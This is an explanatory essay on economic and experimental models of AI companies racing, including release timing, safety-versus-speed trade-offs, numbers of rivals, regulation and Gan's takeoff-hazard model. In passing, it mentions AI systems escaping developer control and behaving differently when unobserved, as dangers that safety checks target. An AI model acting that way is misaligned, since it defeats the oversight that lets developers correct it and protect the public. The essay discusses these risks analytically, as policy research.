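The model has two companies and two periods. Each company's product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a profit in each period, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the company releases it, and the company pays for only part of the harm. A release in the first period reveals whether the product is safe, and the company can then withdraw an unsafe product without further damage. A company that waits spends the first period on beta testing, which never identifies a safe product as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. The two products may share flaws, because AI companies build on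 similar methods. If one company releases a safe product first, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other company enters.

Suppose the whole market is worth $100 million a period, each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and the liability for a catastrophe is $100 million. Companies that release together split the market and the liability. For simplicity, suppose also that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and that beta testing finds every fault. Releasing early loses $10 million on average in the first period and teaches the companies nothing they wouldn't learn from testing, so they would earn the most in total if both waited. The table shows one company's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

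| Market share the first company keeps | Both wait | It releases alone | It waits while its rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| 70% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 30.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |

If the first company to release keeps 60 percent of the market, each company waits, whatever its rival does. If it keeps 90 percent, each releases early, whatever its rival does, and both end up with $17.5 million instead of the $22.5 million they would get if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom. At 70 percent, the companies are in a coordination game, where each prefers to do what the other does. Both may still release early because each expects the other to, and Choi and colleagues attribute such a race to the fear of missing out.

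When beta testing is perfect and the two periods count equally, the advantage of going first equals *k* − ½ times the probability that both products are safe. In the example with a 90 percent share, this is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 of the market's value. That is $18 million, which exceeds the $10 million loss from releasing early. Products with similar flaws are more likely to both be safe, so companies that use similar methods are more likely to face each other in the second period. This makes an early lead more valuable, so the spread of similar technology makes a race more likely in the model.

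Less reliable testing can produce the opposite problem. Suppose the chance that both products are unsafe is 60 percent, beta testing catches only three quarters of unsafe products, and the first company to release keeps 60 percent of the market. If its rival waits, a company expects $4 million from releasing and $6.9 million from waiting. If its rival releases, the company expects $10 million from releasing and $16 million from waiting to see whether the rival's product causes a disaster. Each company therefore waits and expects $6.9 million, although each would expect $10 million if both released.

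The companies wait because each hopes to learn from the other. This delay is too long for the companies, but society as a whole is better off for it. Suppose a safe product also gives customers $100 million of benefit per period, and a catastrophe does $300 million of harm in total. If both companies release immediately, society loses $20 million on average, whereas it gains about $1 million if they wait.

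Choi and colleagues also examine how the outcome changes as the danger grows, in a version where liability equals one period's profit and the two periods count equally. When products are slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe, competition makes a race to the bottom possible. As the danger rises, companies may hold back to learn from each other. When it is high enough, no company releases early, with or without competition. Better beta testing makes waiting more valuable but also removes a company's reason to wait for a rival's results, so it does not steadily reduce the problem.

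Even a company without rivals may release at the wrong time. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist is too eager to release when the ratio of total harm to its liability exceeds the ratio of total benefit to its profit. In the last example, total harm is three times the liability and total benefit is twice the profit, so a monopolist would be too eager.

These results show how incentives could work, but they do not measure how much AI companies rush or wait. The model also covers only the release of finished products, so we can learn little from it about dangers that arise while a company is training an AI model. In the model, companies can always withdraw an unsafe product and limit the damage. If they could not, the knowledge they gained by releasing it would be worthless, as in the bandit problem where a bad draw destroys everything.

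### Learning about harm in small steps

In Choi and colleagues' model, companies either release a product to the whole market or keep it back. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology when people can learn about its dangers over time. As Choi and colleagues summarise the result, adoption should be gradual and follow a convex path, starting slowly and then accelerating.

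Releasing a product to a few users first limits the harm it can do. Suppose a product has a 60 percent chance of a fault that would do $300 million of harm if everyone used it. Releasing it to everyone would cause $180 million of harm on average. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, releasing it to 1 percent of them first would cause an average of $1.8 million of harm at that stage. The company can then withdraw the product or expand the release. Because a small trial may miss a rare fault, the company should expand in stages instead of releasing the product to everyone after one good result.

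Competition makes gradual release harder, because a company that starts with 1 percent of users may lose the rest to a rival that starts with all of them. Choi and colleagues report that Joshua Gans (2025) found postponing AI adoption worthwhile only in some cases, depending on how people learn about the harm and whether they can reverse it. Waiting for tests makes sense if they can reveal a fault. But if only use can reveal it, a small release would be better than a ban, because people would learn nothing about the fault under a ban.

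A small release is safe only if the harm stays small too. A biased hiring tool that ten companies use can harm only the people who apply to those ten. But a single copy of an AI system might do as much damage as a million copies if it could escape its developer's control or if it helped one user make a deadly pathogen. The company would have to learn about these dangers before anyone outside used the system, and even an internal test might be too late for a system that could escape.

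## Why might AI developers choose less safety than they themselves want?

In September 2026, days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

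One explanation is that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Precautions take time, so a company that adopts them alone falls behind, even if all its rivals would also prefer to be more careful. Several economists and philosophers have modelled how much safety the companies would give up.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposes a simple model that later papers build on or dispute. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

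If μ is large, winning depends mostly on skill, so a team gains little by cutting precautions. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and in the only equilibrium, no team takes any precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is that they can let a rival finish first.

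Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The teams then all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because a team's own success is worth 1 to it and a rival's is worth 1 − *e*. But lowering safety also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so the teams choose *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

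With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's average payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would win just as often and earn 0.5 on average.

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

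For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and hostility is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an average payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives it 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its own safety and win.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 4, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At this value, the largest possible difference in skill is worth four times as much as dropping every precaution.

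| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Reducing hostility never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, though the table includes an exception. When hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, a race with five teams is slightly safer than a race with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

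In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. It is usually most dangerous for them to know everyone's, because a leader that knows it is only slightly ahead won't risk spending time on safety. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. They also find that in some cases, when hostility is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

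The model shows that companies can end up with less safety than they want even if nobody underestimates the danger. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the values of *e* and μ for frontier AI. It also assumes a race that someone eventually wins, whereas Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They think the pressure remains in such a race if the companies are close together and leading is worth something, and they cite research suggesting that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

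### When knowing about rivals calms a race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with even a tiny advantage is certain to win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that this is extreme, because AI developers can make progress with more computing power or better algorithms, and nobody can be sure which effort will succeed first. They instead study a race between two teams in which a better score only makes winning more likely. They call the race decisive if a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limiting case, in which decisiveness is infinite.

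Teams that discover they are close may cut precautions to get ahead, while teams that discover they are far apart have less reason to. Suppose that a cut in safety raises a team's score by 0.1, and that the chance of winning follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a steepness of 10. If the team is level with its rival, the cut raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent. If it is 0.5 behind, the cut raises its chance from 0.7 to 1.8 percent, which is hardly worth a greater risk of disaster.

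Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge does more to discourage risk-taking, because only teams that are nearly level still have much reason to cut corners. Teams that don't know how they compare with their rivals keep taking risks in case they are close.

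Ignorance of a rival can weaken caution, as shown by the Manhattan Project's response to the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of this. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that Compton later said he would stop if the chance were above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test, for example, produced an explosion two and a half times as powerful as the designers had calculated.

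According to Emery and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay to allow time for more calculations and tests. They think the government went ahead partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race, because Germany was not close.

Emery and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a company that comes second may have a dangerous AI system too. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners and each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. Hostility does more harm under these conditions and when the race is highly decisive.

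These results make it hard to say in general whether AI companies should reveal their progress. Publishing capabilities could reduce safety when two or three companies are nearly tied and a small lead wins the whole market. It could improve safety when one company is far ahead or a small lead is worth little.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Armstrong and colleagues don't explain what a team's resources are or why it has to trade safety for speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between the two. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to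 end in catastrophe but delays it. The companies believe that being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe harms all of them.

Each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed when it has more competitors. So if a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies can expect to gain from AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they expect to lose but race anyway.

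According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it was in the race, so the company may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

A small example shows how developers can choose less safety than they want. Suppose a company's chance of reaching AGI in a given year is proportional to its spending on speed, and the chance of disaster equals the share of the winner's budget spent on speed. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, every company loses 50 if there is one, and interest is 5 percent a year. A company that spent everything on speed would take an average of 40 years to reach AGI with a small budget and two and a half years with a large one.

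| Companies | Chance of disaster, small budgets | Chance of disaster, large budgets | Average value of AGI to each company, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 19% | 72 |
| 2 | 32% | 27% | 23 |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 10 | 36% | 37% | −12 |

With ten companies and large budgets, each company loses 12 on average when AGI arrives. Each gains 6 from its one-in-ten chance of the prize and loses 19 from the danger of disaster (the figures are rounded). A company that dropped out would give up the 6 and still lose nearly all of the 19, so no company gains by leaving, even though all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI.

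The first two columns of percentages also show why giving companies more resources can lower or raise the risk. A company that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon, which is a reason to spend on speed even without a rival. Larger budgets bring AGI closer anyway, so the company can spend a larger share on safety. With ten companies, each expects to lose from AGI and so has a reason to hold back and postpone it. Larger budgets make AGI arrive soon whatever any one company does, so that reason weakens and competitive pressure outweighs it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal in their model, where more resources per company always make AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the danger changes direction at the critical market size.

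In the example, a company without rivals still accepts a 19 percent chance of disaster. A lone team in Armstrong and colleagues' model accepts no such risk, because precautions there never delay the reward. The danger that would remain without competition therefore depends on how impatient companies are and how much of the harm they would bear.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from a model of when to deploy AGI. If every company would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe whoever deploys first, that loss cancels out when a company compares going first with letting a rival do so. The size of the loss then has no deterrent effect. In the example with ten companies, if a company would lose 19 whether it stayed or left, raising the loss to 190 would not change its decision.

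That argument works only if a company's own actions can't affect the chance of disaster. In the example, a company that spends less on speed makes its own AGI safer, and a larger loss would lead it to spend less. Cancellation is more plausible when a company is deciding whether to race than when it is deciding how carefully to race, and more plausible for one of ten companies than for one of two.

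In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a rule that binds every company reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a company can want the rule for selfish reasons. This is one reason an executive might call for regulation while spending billions on development. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft asked for such a rule in 2018, when it called for regulation of facial recognition, including a duty on companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks. Without such a duty, safeguards against misuse might cost a company more than it gained from them.

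None of this proves that competition drives AI companies. An executive who wanted to look responsible might also ask for rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that underinvestment in safety due to competition was by then a familiar result in such models. That result depends largely on the models' assumptions, and different assumptions can lead to restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

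### Why two rivals may be worse than ten

Polborn's 2025 model contradicts his later work with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda on the number of companies. In the 2025 model, each player decides how much to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and a player's chance of winning depends on how strong its technology is relative to the others'. The technology destroys everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The risk of this depends only on the loosest restrictions, since one player crossing the threshold is enough.

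In this model, a player has no reason to be more careful than the others. Once a rival has loosened its restrictions, everyone faces the danger, and a player that stays strict lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose the same level of restriction in every equilibrium where they don't choose at random. The player that values winning most determines which levels can last, because it is the first to be tempted to loosen restrictions further. If strength is decisive enough, all players drop nearly every restriction, even if each fears catastrophe far more than it values winning.

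Polborn finds that the danger increases when the number of developers goes from one to two. Adding more rivals after that makes the players less reckless, provided that winning is worth little compared with avoiding catastrophe. As in the contest described earlier, each player makes less effort when there are more of them, because one player's extra effort is less likely to decide the result. Total effort still rises in that contest, but the total doesn't matter if the danger depends on the most reckless player.

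Suppose the benefit of winning equals the harm from a catastrophe, each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and the danger rises at a constant rate with the strength of the strongest technology. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is then about 14 percent with two players and 8 percent with ten. Another equilibrium always exists, in which everyone is as reckless as possible because no single player can reduce the danger by holding back.

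In both models, one competitor is enough to make a developer less careful. The models differ on what happens when more competitors enter, and the answer depends on what causes the disaster. If each company that builds a powerful system adds a separate chance of failure, more companies should mean more danger. But if they all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain method is controllable at all, adding a company that goes no further than the rest adds little danger. Polborn also assumes a fixed set of players. In practice, a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally reckless, and in this model that player would set the level of risk for everybody.

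### Testing an AI race on people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave as the models of AI races suggest. They paired participants recruited online, and each played a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe, they earned 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds.

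The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who always choose Safe earn an average of 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe average 61 if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. In the two riskier games, then, both players do much worse by racing than by being careful. Yet even at 90 percent, a player has an incentive to take one more unsafe step than a careful rival. In a nine-round game, making a single unsafe move against a rival who always chooses Safe raises a player's average payoff from 59 to about 99.

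Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before the experiment so that they couldn't choose them to fit the data. They expected fewer unsafe choices at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often. They also expected a participant's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group after registering the predictions.

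The clearest other pattern was that participants responded to their rivals. This analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting from the second round. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

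The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant without first-round choices. But among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

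The rules may also explain part of the pattern. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe, collect the extra points and run no risk. Trailing players may therefore have acted out of calculation rather than fear. This fits the theory of tournaments discussed earlier, in which laggards gamble because they have little to lose. Unlike a losing player in the game, however, a real company that is behind could still cause a disaster.

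Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their analysis of these patterns was exploratory and can't show that a rival's move caused the response, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one. A player's setback hurt no one else, and the stakes were game points in a short online task. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, helped to fund Han's work, but both registered predictions failed, which suggests that the funding did not decide the results.

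The experiment is some evidence that people match a rival's unsafe behaviour, as one would expect in a coordination game. This suggests that one company's visible shortcut could spread to others. The experiment is not good evidence that companies would ignore a large change in the danger, because the two higher risk levels were both high and a little racing was worthwhile at either.

### Why drug companies don't skip their trials

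Competition doesn't always make companies neglect safety. Drug companies race to file patents and reach customers, and a few months can be worth a great deal of money, yet they put new medicines through years of trials. If rivalry alone led to recklessness, they would probably sell untested drugs.

Askell and colleagues give three reasons why companies in most industries invest in safety. Customers avoid products they think are dangerous, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set standards. All three apply to drugs, but regulation most directly removes the advantage of rushing. A company can't sell a new drug until trials have shown that it is safe and effective, so skipping the trials would delay the drug's release.

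In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a minimum safety standard could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) know that one leads by 0.3. Without a standard, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 and still win, because the second team would give up every precaution to overtake it. If a regulator prevents both from going below 0.6, the second team can't cut safety as far, so the leader can exceed the minimum, choosing 0.9, and still win. The chance of disaster then falls from 70 to 10 percent.

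Drug companies still respond to time pressure where the rules leave them a choice. The studies of cancer trials showed that they prefer diseases for which they can finish a trial quickly. Competition affects which drugs they develop more than whether they test them.

Askell and colleagues think AI companies have the same three incentives, but in a weaker form. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex AI system is safe, partly because even experts struggle to explain its decisions. Customers therefore can't refuse to buy the riskier product or insist on a lower price for it, so a careful company gets little reward. Askell and colleagues also note that it was unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system harmed the public.

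The timing of the danger also differs. A drug trial limits harm to its patients, but if an AI system were dangerous during training, a standard that applied only at the point of sale would not protect anyone from it. The drug industry is good evidence that competition and safety can coexist under a strict common standard, but not that they would coexist without one.

Companies are also careful because they fear for their reputation, especially if they expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. And people who run AI companies don't care only about profit. Askell and colleagues assume a pure profit motive to examine a worst case, and warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them act that way. But even a conscientious developer may race because it fears what a careless rival would build. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that distrust has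 the same effect as hostility.

### Precautions that also make AI better

All these models treat safety and speed as a trade-off, but some safety work makes an AI model easier to sell. It can also speed up research, since AI models that follow instructions reliably are more useful to developers. Emery and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety and research progress are complements, meaning that investing in one makes the other more valuable. In that case, a company trying to move quickly would have a reason to spend more on safety.

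Precautions that also speed up the work can weaken a race to the bottom considerably. In the example with a lead of 0.3, suppose that precautions speed up the work up to a level of 0.6 and slow it down beyond that. Neither team would then go below 0.6, since doing so would make it slower. The result is the same as with the regulator's minimum, and the leader can go up to 0.9 without falling behind.

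The gap between 0.9 and complete safety remains because a company in a race will take the precautions that help it win and spend less on the rest. Making a model polite and obedient in ordinary use helps sales. Spending a month checking whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching may only delay the launch, unless the check finds a fault that customers would have noticed. If the worst dangers are rare or appear only in more capable systems, the precautions against them are the least likely to recover their cost.

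Better safety methods may also make it worthwhile to build more powerful systems, just as better brakes let people drive faster. Whether the total danger falls then depends on how much more powerful a developer makes its systems in response. How closely safety and progress go together depends partly on the technology, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

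## How much of the speed comes from rivalry, and how much would remain without it?

Rivalry can make companies hurry, but the models described so far don't measure how much of the hurry it causes. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November 2026. By Gan's figures, competition for the prize accounts for about two thirds of the extra danger in a very dangerous race and less than half in a milder one. Fudenberg and Koh study when companies would stop rather than how fast they would go. In some of their cases, two rivals go no further than a company alone would.

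### The value of a month's delay

Gan's model follows three companies through a takeoff period, which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research, which always gets 5 percent. A company that devotes half its computing power to capability research gets through the period in 18 months. One that devotes a quarter takes only 22 months, because computing power doubles every six months and the slower company does more of its research later, when it has more computing power.

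In the model, a catastrophe is a loss of control over AI or a similarly disastrous failure. The hazard grows with the capability of the systems in use and with how fast they improve, and it shrinks as companies learn about safety. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. Delay therefore lets a company reach each level better prepared, but it also lengthens the time spent there.

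Gan uses "the value of a month" for the net benefit of one more month of delay, measured as the reduction in cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). When all three companies go at full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the chance is 75 percent. If all three took one more month, *H* would fall by about 0.083 and the chance to about 73 percent. The value of a month shrinks as the companies slow down, so eventually another month isn't worth the wait.

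Three factors determine where that point lies. Companies discount later rewards, and at 3 percent a year, finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent of a company's expected payoff. Finishing a month sooner also improves the company's odds of winning the commercial prize, which is worth another 2.5 percent. Finally, there is a hazard externality, because a catastrophe would destroy all three companies but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total.

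A racing company therefore gains 2.75 percent by saving a month and counts a third of the harm it adds. It accepts another month of delay only if a third of the month's value is at least 2.75 percent, so the full value must be at least 8.25 percent. In general, the threshold is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and *κ* measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds. In this case the threshold is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent.

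Under a common rule, all three companies use the same research share, which Gan sets to maximise their joint payoff. No company can then gain on the others, and together they take the whole loss into account. They keep delaying until the value of a month falls to 0.25 percent. The table compares the outcomes. The 37-month figure comes from putting the research share into Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period.

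| | Delay if a month is worth at least | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With *N* = 1, the threshold is also 0.25 percent, so a company that never had rivals would take 69 months too. In this model, then, very little of the speed would remain without rivalry. The remaining 6 percent chance of catastrophe is the level the companies prefer, since Gan assumes they ignore harm to everyone else.

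### Why the order matters

Removing the contest from the race first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent.

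The order matters because the forces multiply. The contest makes saving a month 11 times as valuable to a company (2.75 percent instead of 0.25), and the hazard externality triples the threshold, so together they raise the threshold 33-fold. A company with no prize to fight for has little reason to hurry, even if it ignores two thirds of the harm. One that fights for the prize but counts all of the harm hurries somewhat more, though still far less than a racing company. Neither order is the right one, so we can divide the result into separate parts only by adopting a convention, such as averaging the two orders. The same was true of the prize and rivalry in the simple contest described earlier.

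### A race that Gan assumed

The racing speed is an assumption. Gan supposed that three racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make this worthwhile for them. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. An advantage of that size isn't absurd, but Gan did not estimate it from data on AI markets.

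In this model, Gan therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other two forces don't explain. Real companies may also hurry because they want revenue from customers now, which Gan leaves out of their payoffs, or because their researchers are curious. If a company hurried for those reasons, Gan's calculation would misattribute that speed to the contest for the prize.

The figures for danger are judgments. According to Gan, the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, as does an estimate that the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan used the 40 percent to work out how much safety research achieves, assuming that a 12-month pause would have the same effect as that regulation. The estimate of what safety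 research achieves matters a great deal, because if the research taught the companies nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

The assumed level of danger also changes the answer. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and found that the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second, and 44 percent on average. When the danger is lower, a racing company avoids less harm by delaying for a month, so it needs less reason to hurry. The value of a month at racing speed is then only 1.7 percent, and discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 of that. Below a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, those two forces alone would push companies past the assumed speed, so the contest would explain none of the gap.

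Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the figure for a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. That is a reasonable judgment about the danger, but a company acts on how much danger it believes there is. A company that believed in a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would need a very strong reason to race anyway, so Gan's calculation has to assume strong rivalry. Hassabis and Amodei have both indicated that they don't think disaster is the most likely outcome. If they act on a much lower figure than 75 percent, weaker rivalry would be enough to explain the same speed.

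Other changes matter less. When Gan varied the assumptions one at a time, removing the contest first closed 69 to 96 percent of the gap. The average over both orders fell below half only in the case with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If the takeoff period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies devote exactly half of their computing power to research. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so hurrying avoids more exposure to it, and a month of delay achieves less. With the contest at its original strength and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, companies put everything they can into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 percent to 77 or 79 percent.

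The common rule is also extreme, because a research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt and few governments or shareholders would wait nearly six years. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, it can lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 47 percent. Most of the 69-point gap therefore depends on a much longer delay.

### More rivals and better safety research

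With two companies instead of three, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent, and the chance is 81 percent. Gan gives each added company its own computing power in this model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find more danger with more companies when the companies split a fixed pool of resources. In Polborn's (2025) model, however, additional rivals make everyone less reckless.

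Gan's result depends partly on how the model adds up danger across companies. In the main version, three companies at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two, so each new company reduces the share of the harm that any one company takes into account. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies don't necessarily speed up as more enter, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

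Racing companies also cancel out some of the benefit of better safety research. If the research became 25 percent more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the improvement also makes delay less valuable, so the companies would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Gan also expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not change the speed of the race.

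### One careful company

If one of the three companies alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Most of this fall comes from the careful company's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because Gan assigns each company a third of the hazard. If the danger depended only on the most advanced company, slowing one of three equally advanced companies would not reduce it unless the others slowed too. But Gan finds that when the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps, a little restraint by one company makes its rivals speed up slightly.

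The careful company could not rely on a promise from its rivals either, because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. At the research share that suits them all, each would gain by secretly speeding up again, since a month of delay is worth 0.25 percent and a racing company requires 8.25 percent.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds one other change that would slow the companies as much as a common rule would. If every company published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same knowledge and reach the end of the takeoff period together, so there would be no contest to get ahead.

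The hazard externality would also disappear if the companies published their findings. When findings are private, a company that works harder gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the harm. When findings are published, its extra work is only a third of the common effort, so it brings the finish forward by a third as much, and the company still counts a third of the harm. The gain and the harm are back in proportion, so the company makes the same choice as under the common rule. As in the earlier examples of strategic experimentation, companies that can learn from each other do less research. In those examples they do too little, but here the companies as a group want the reduction.

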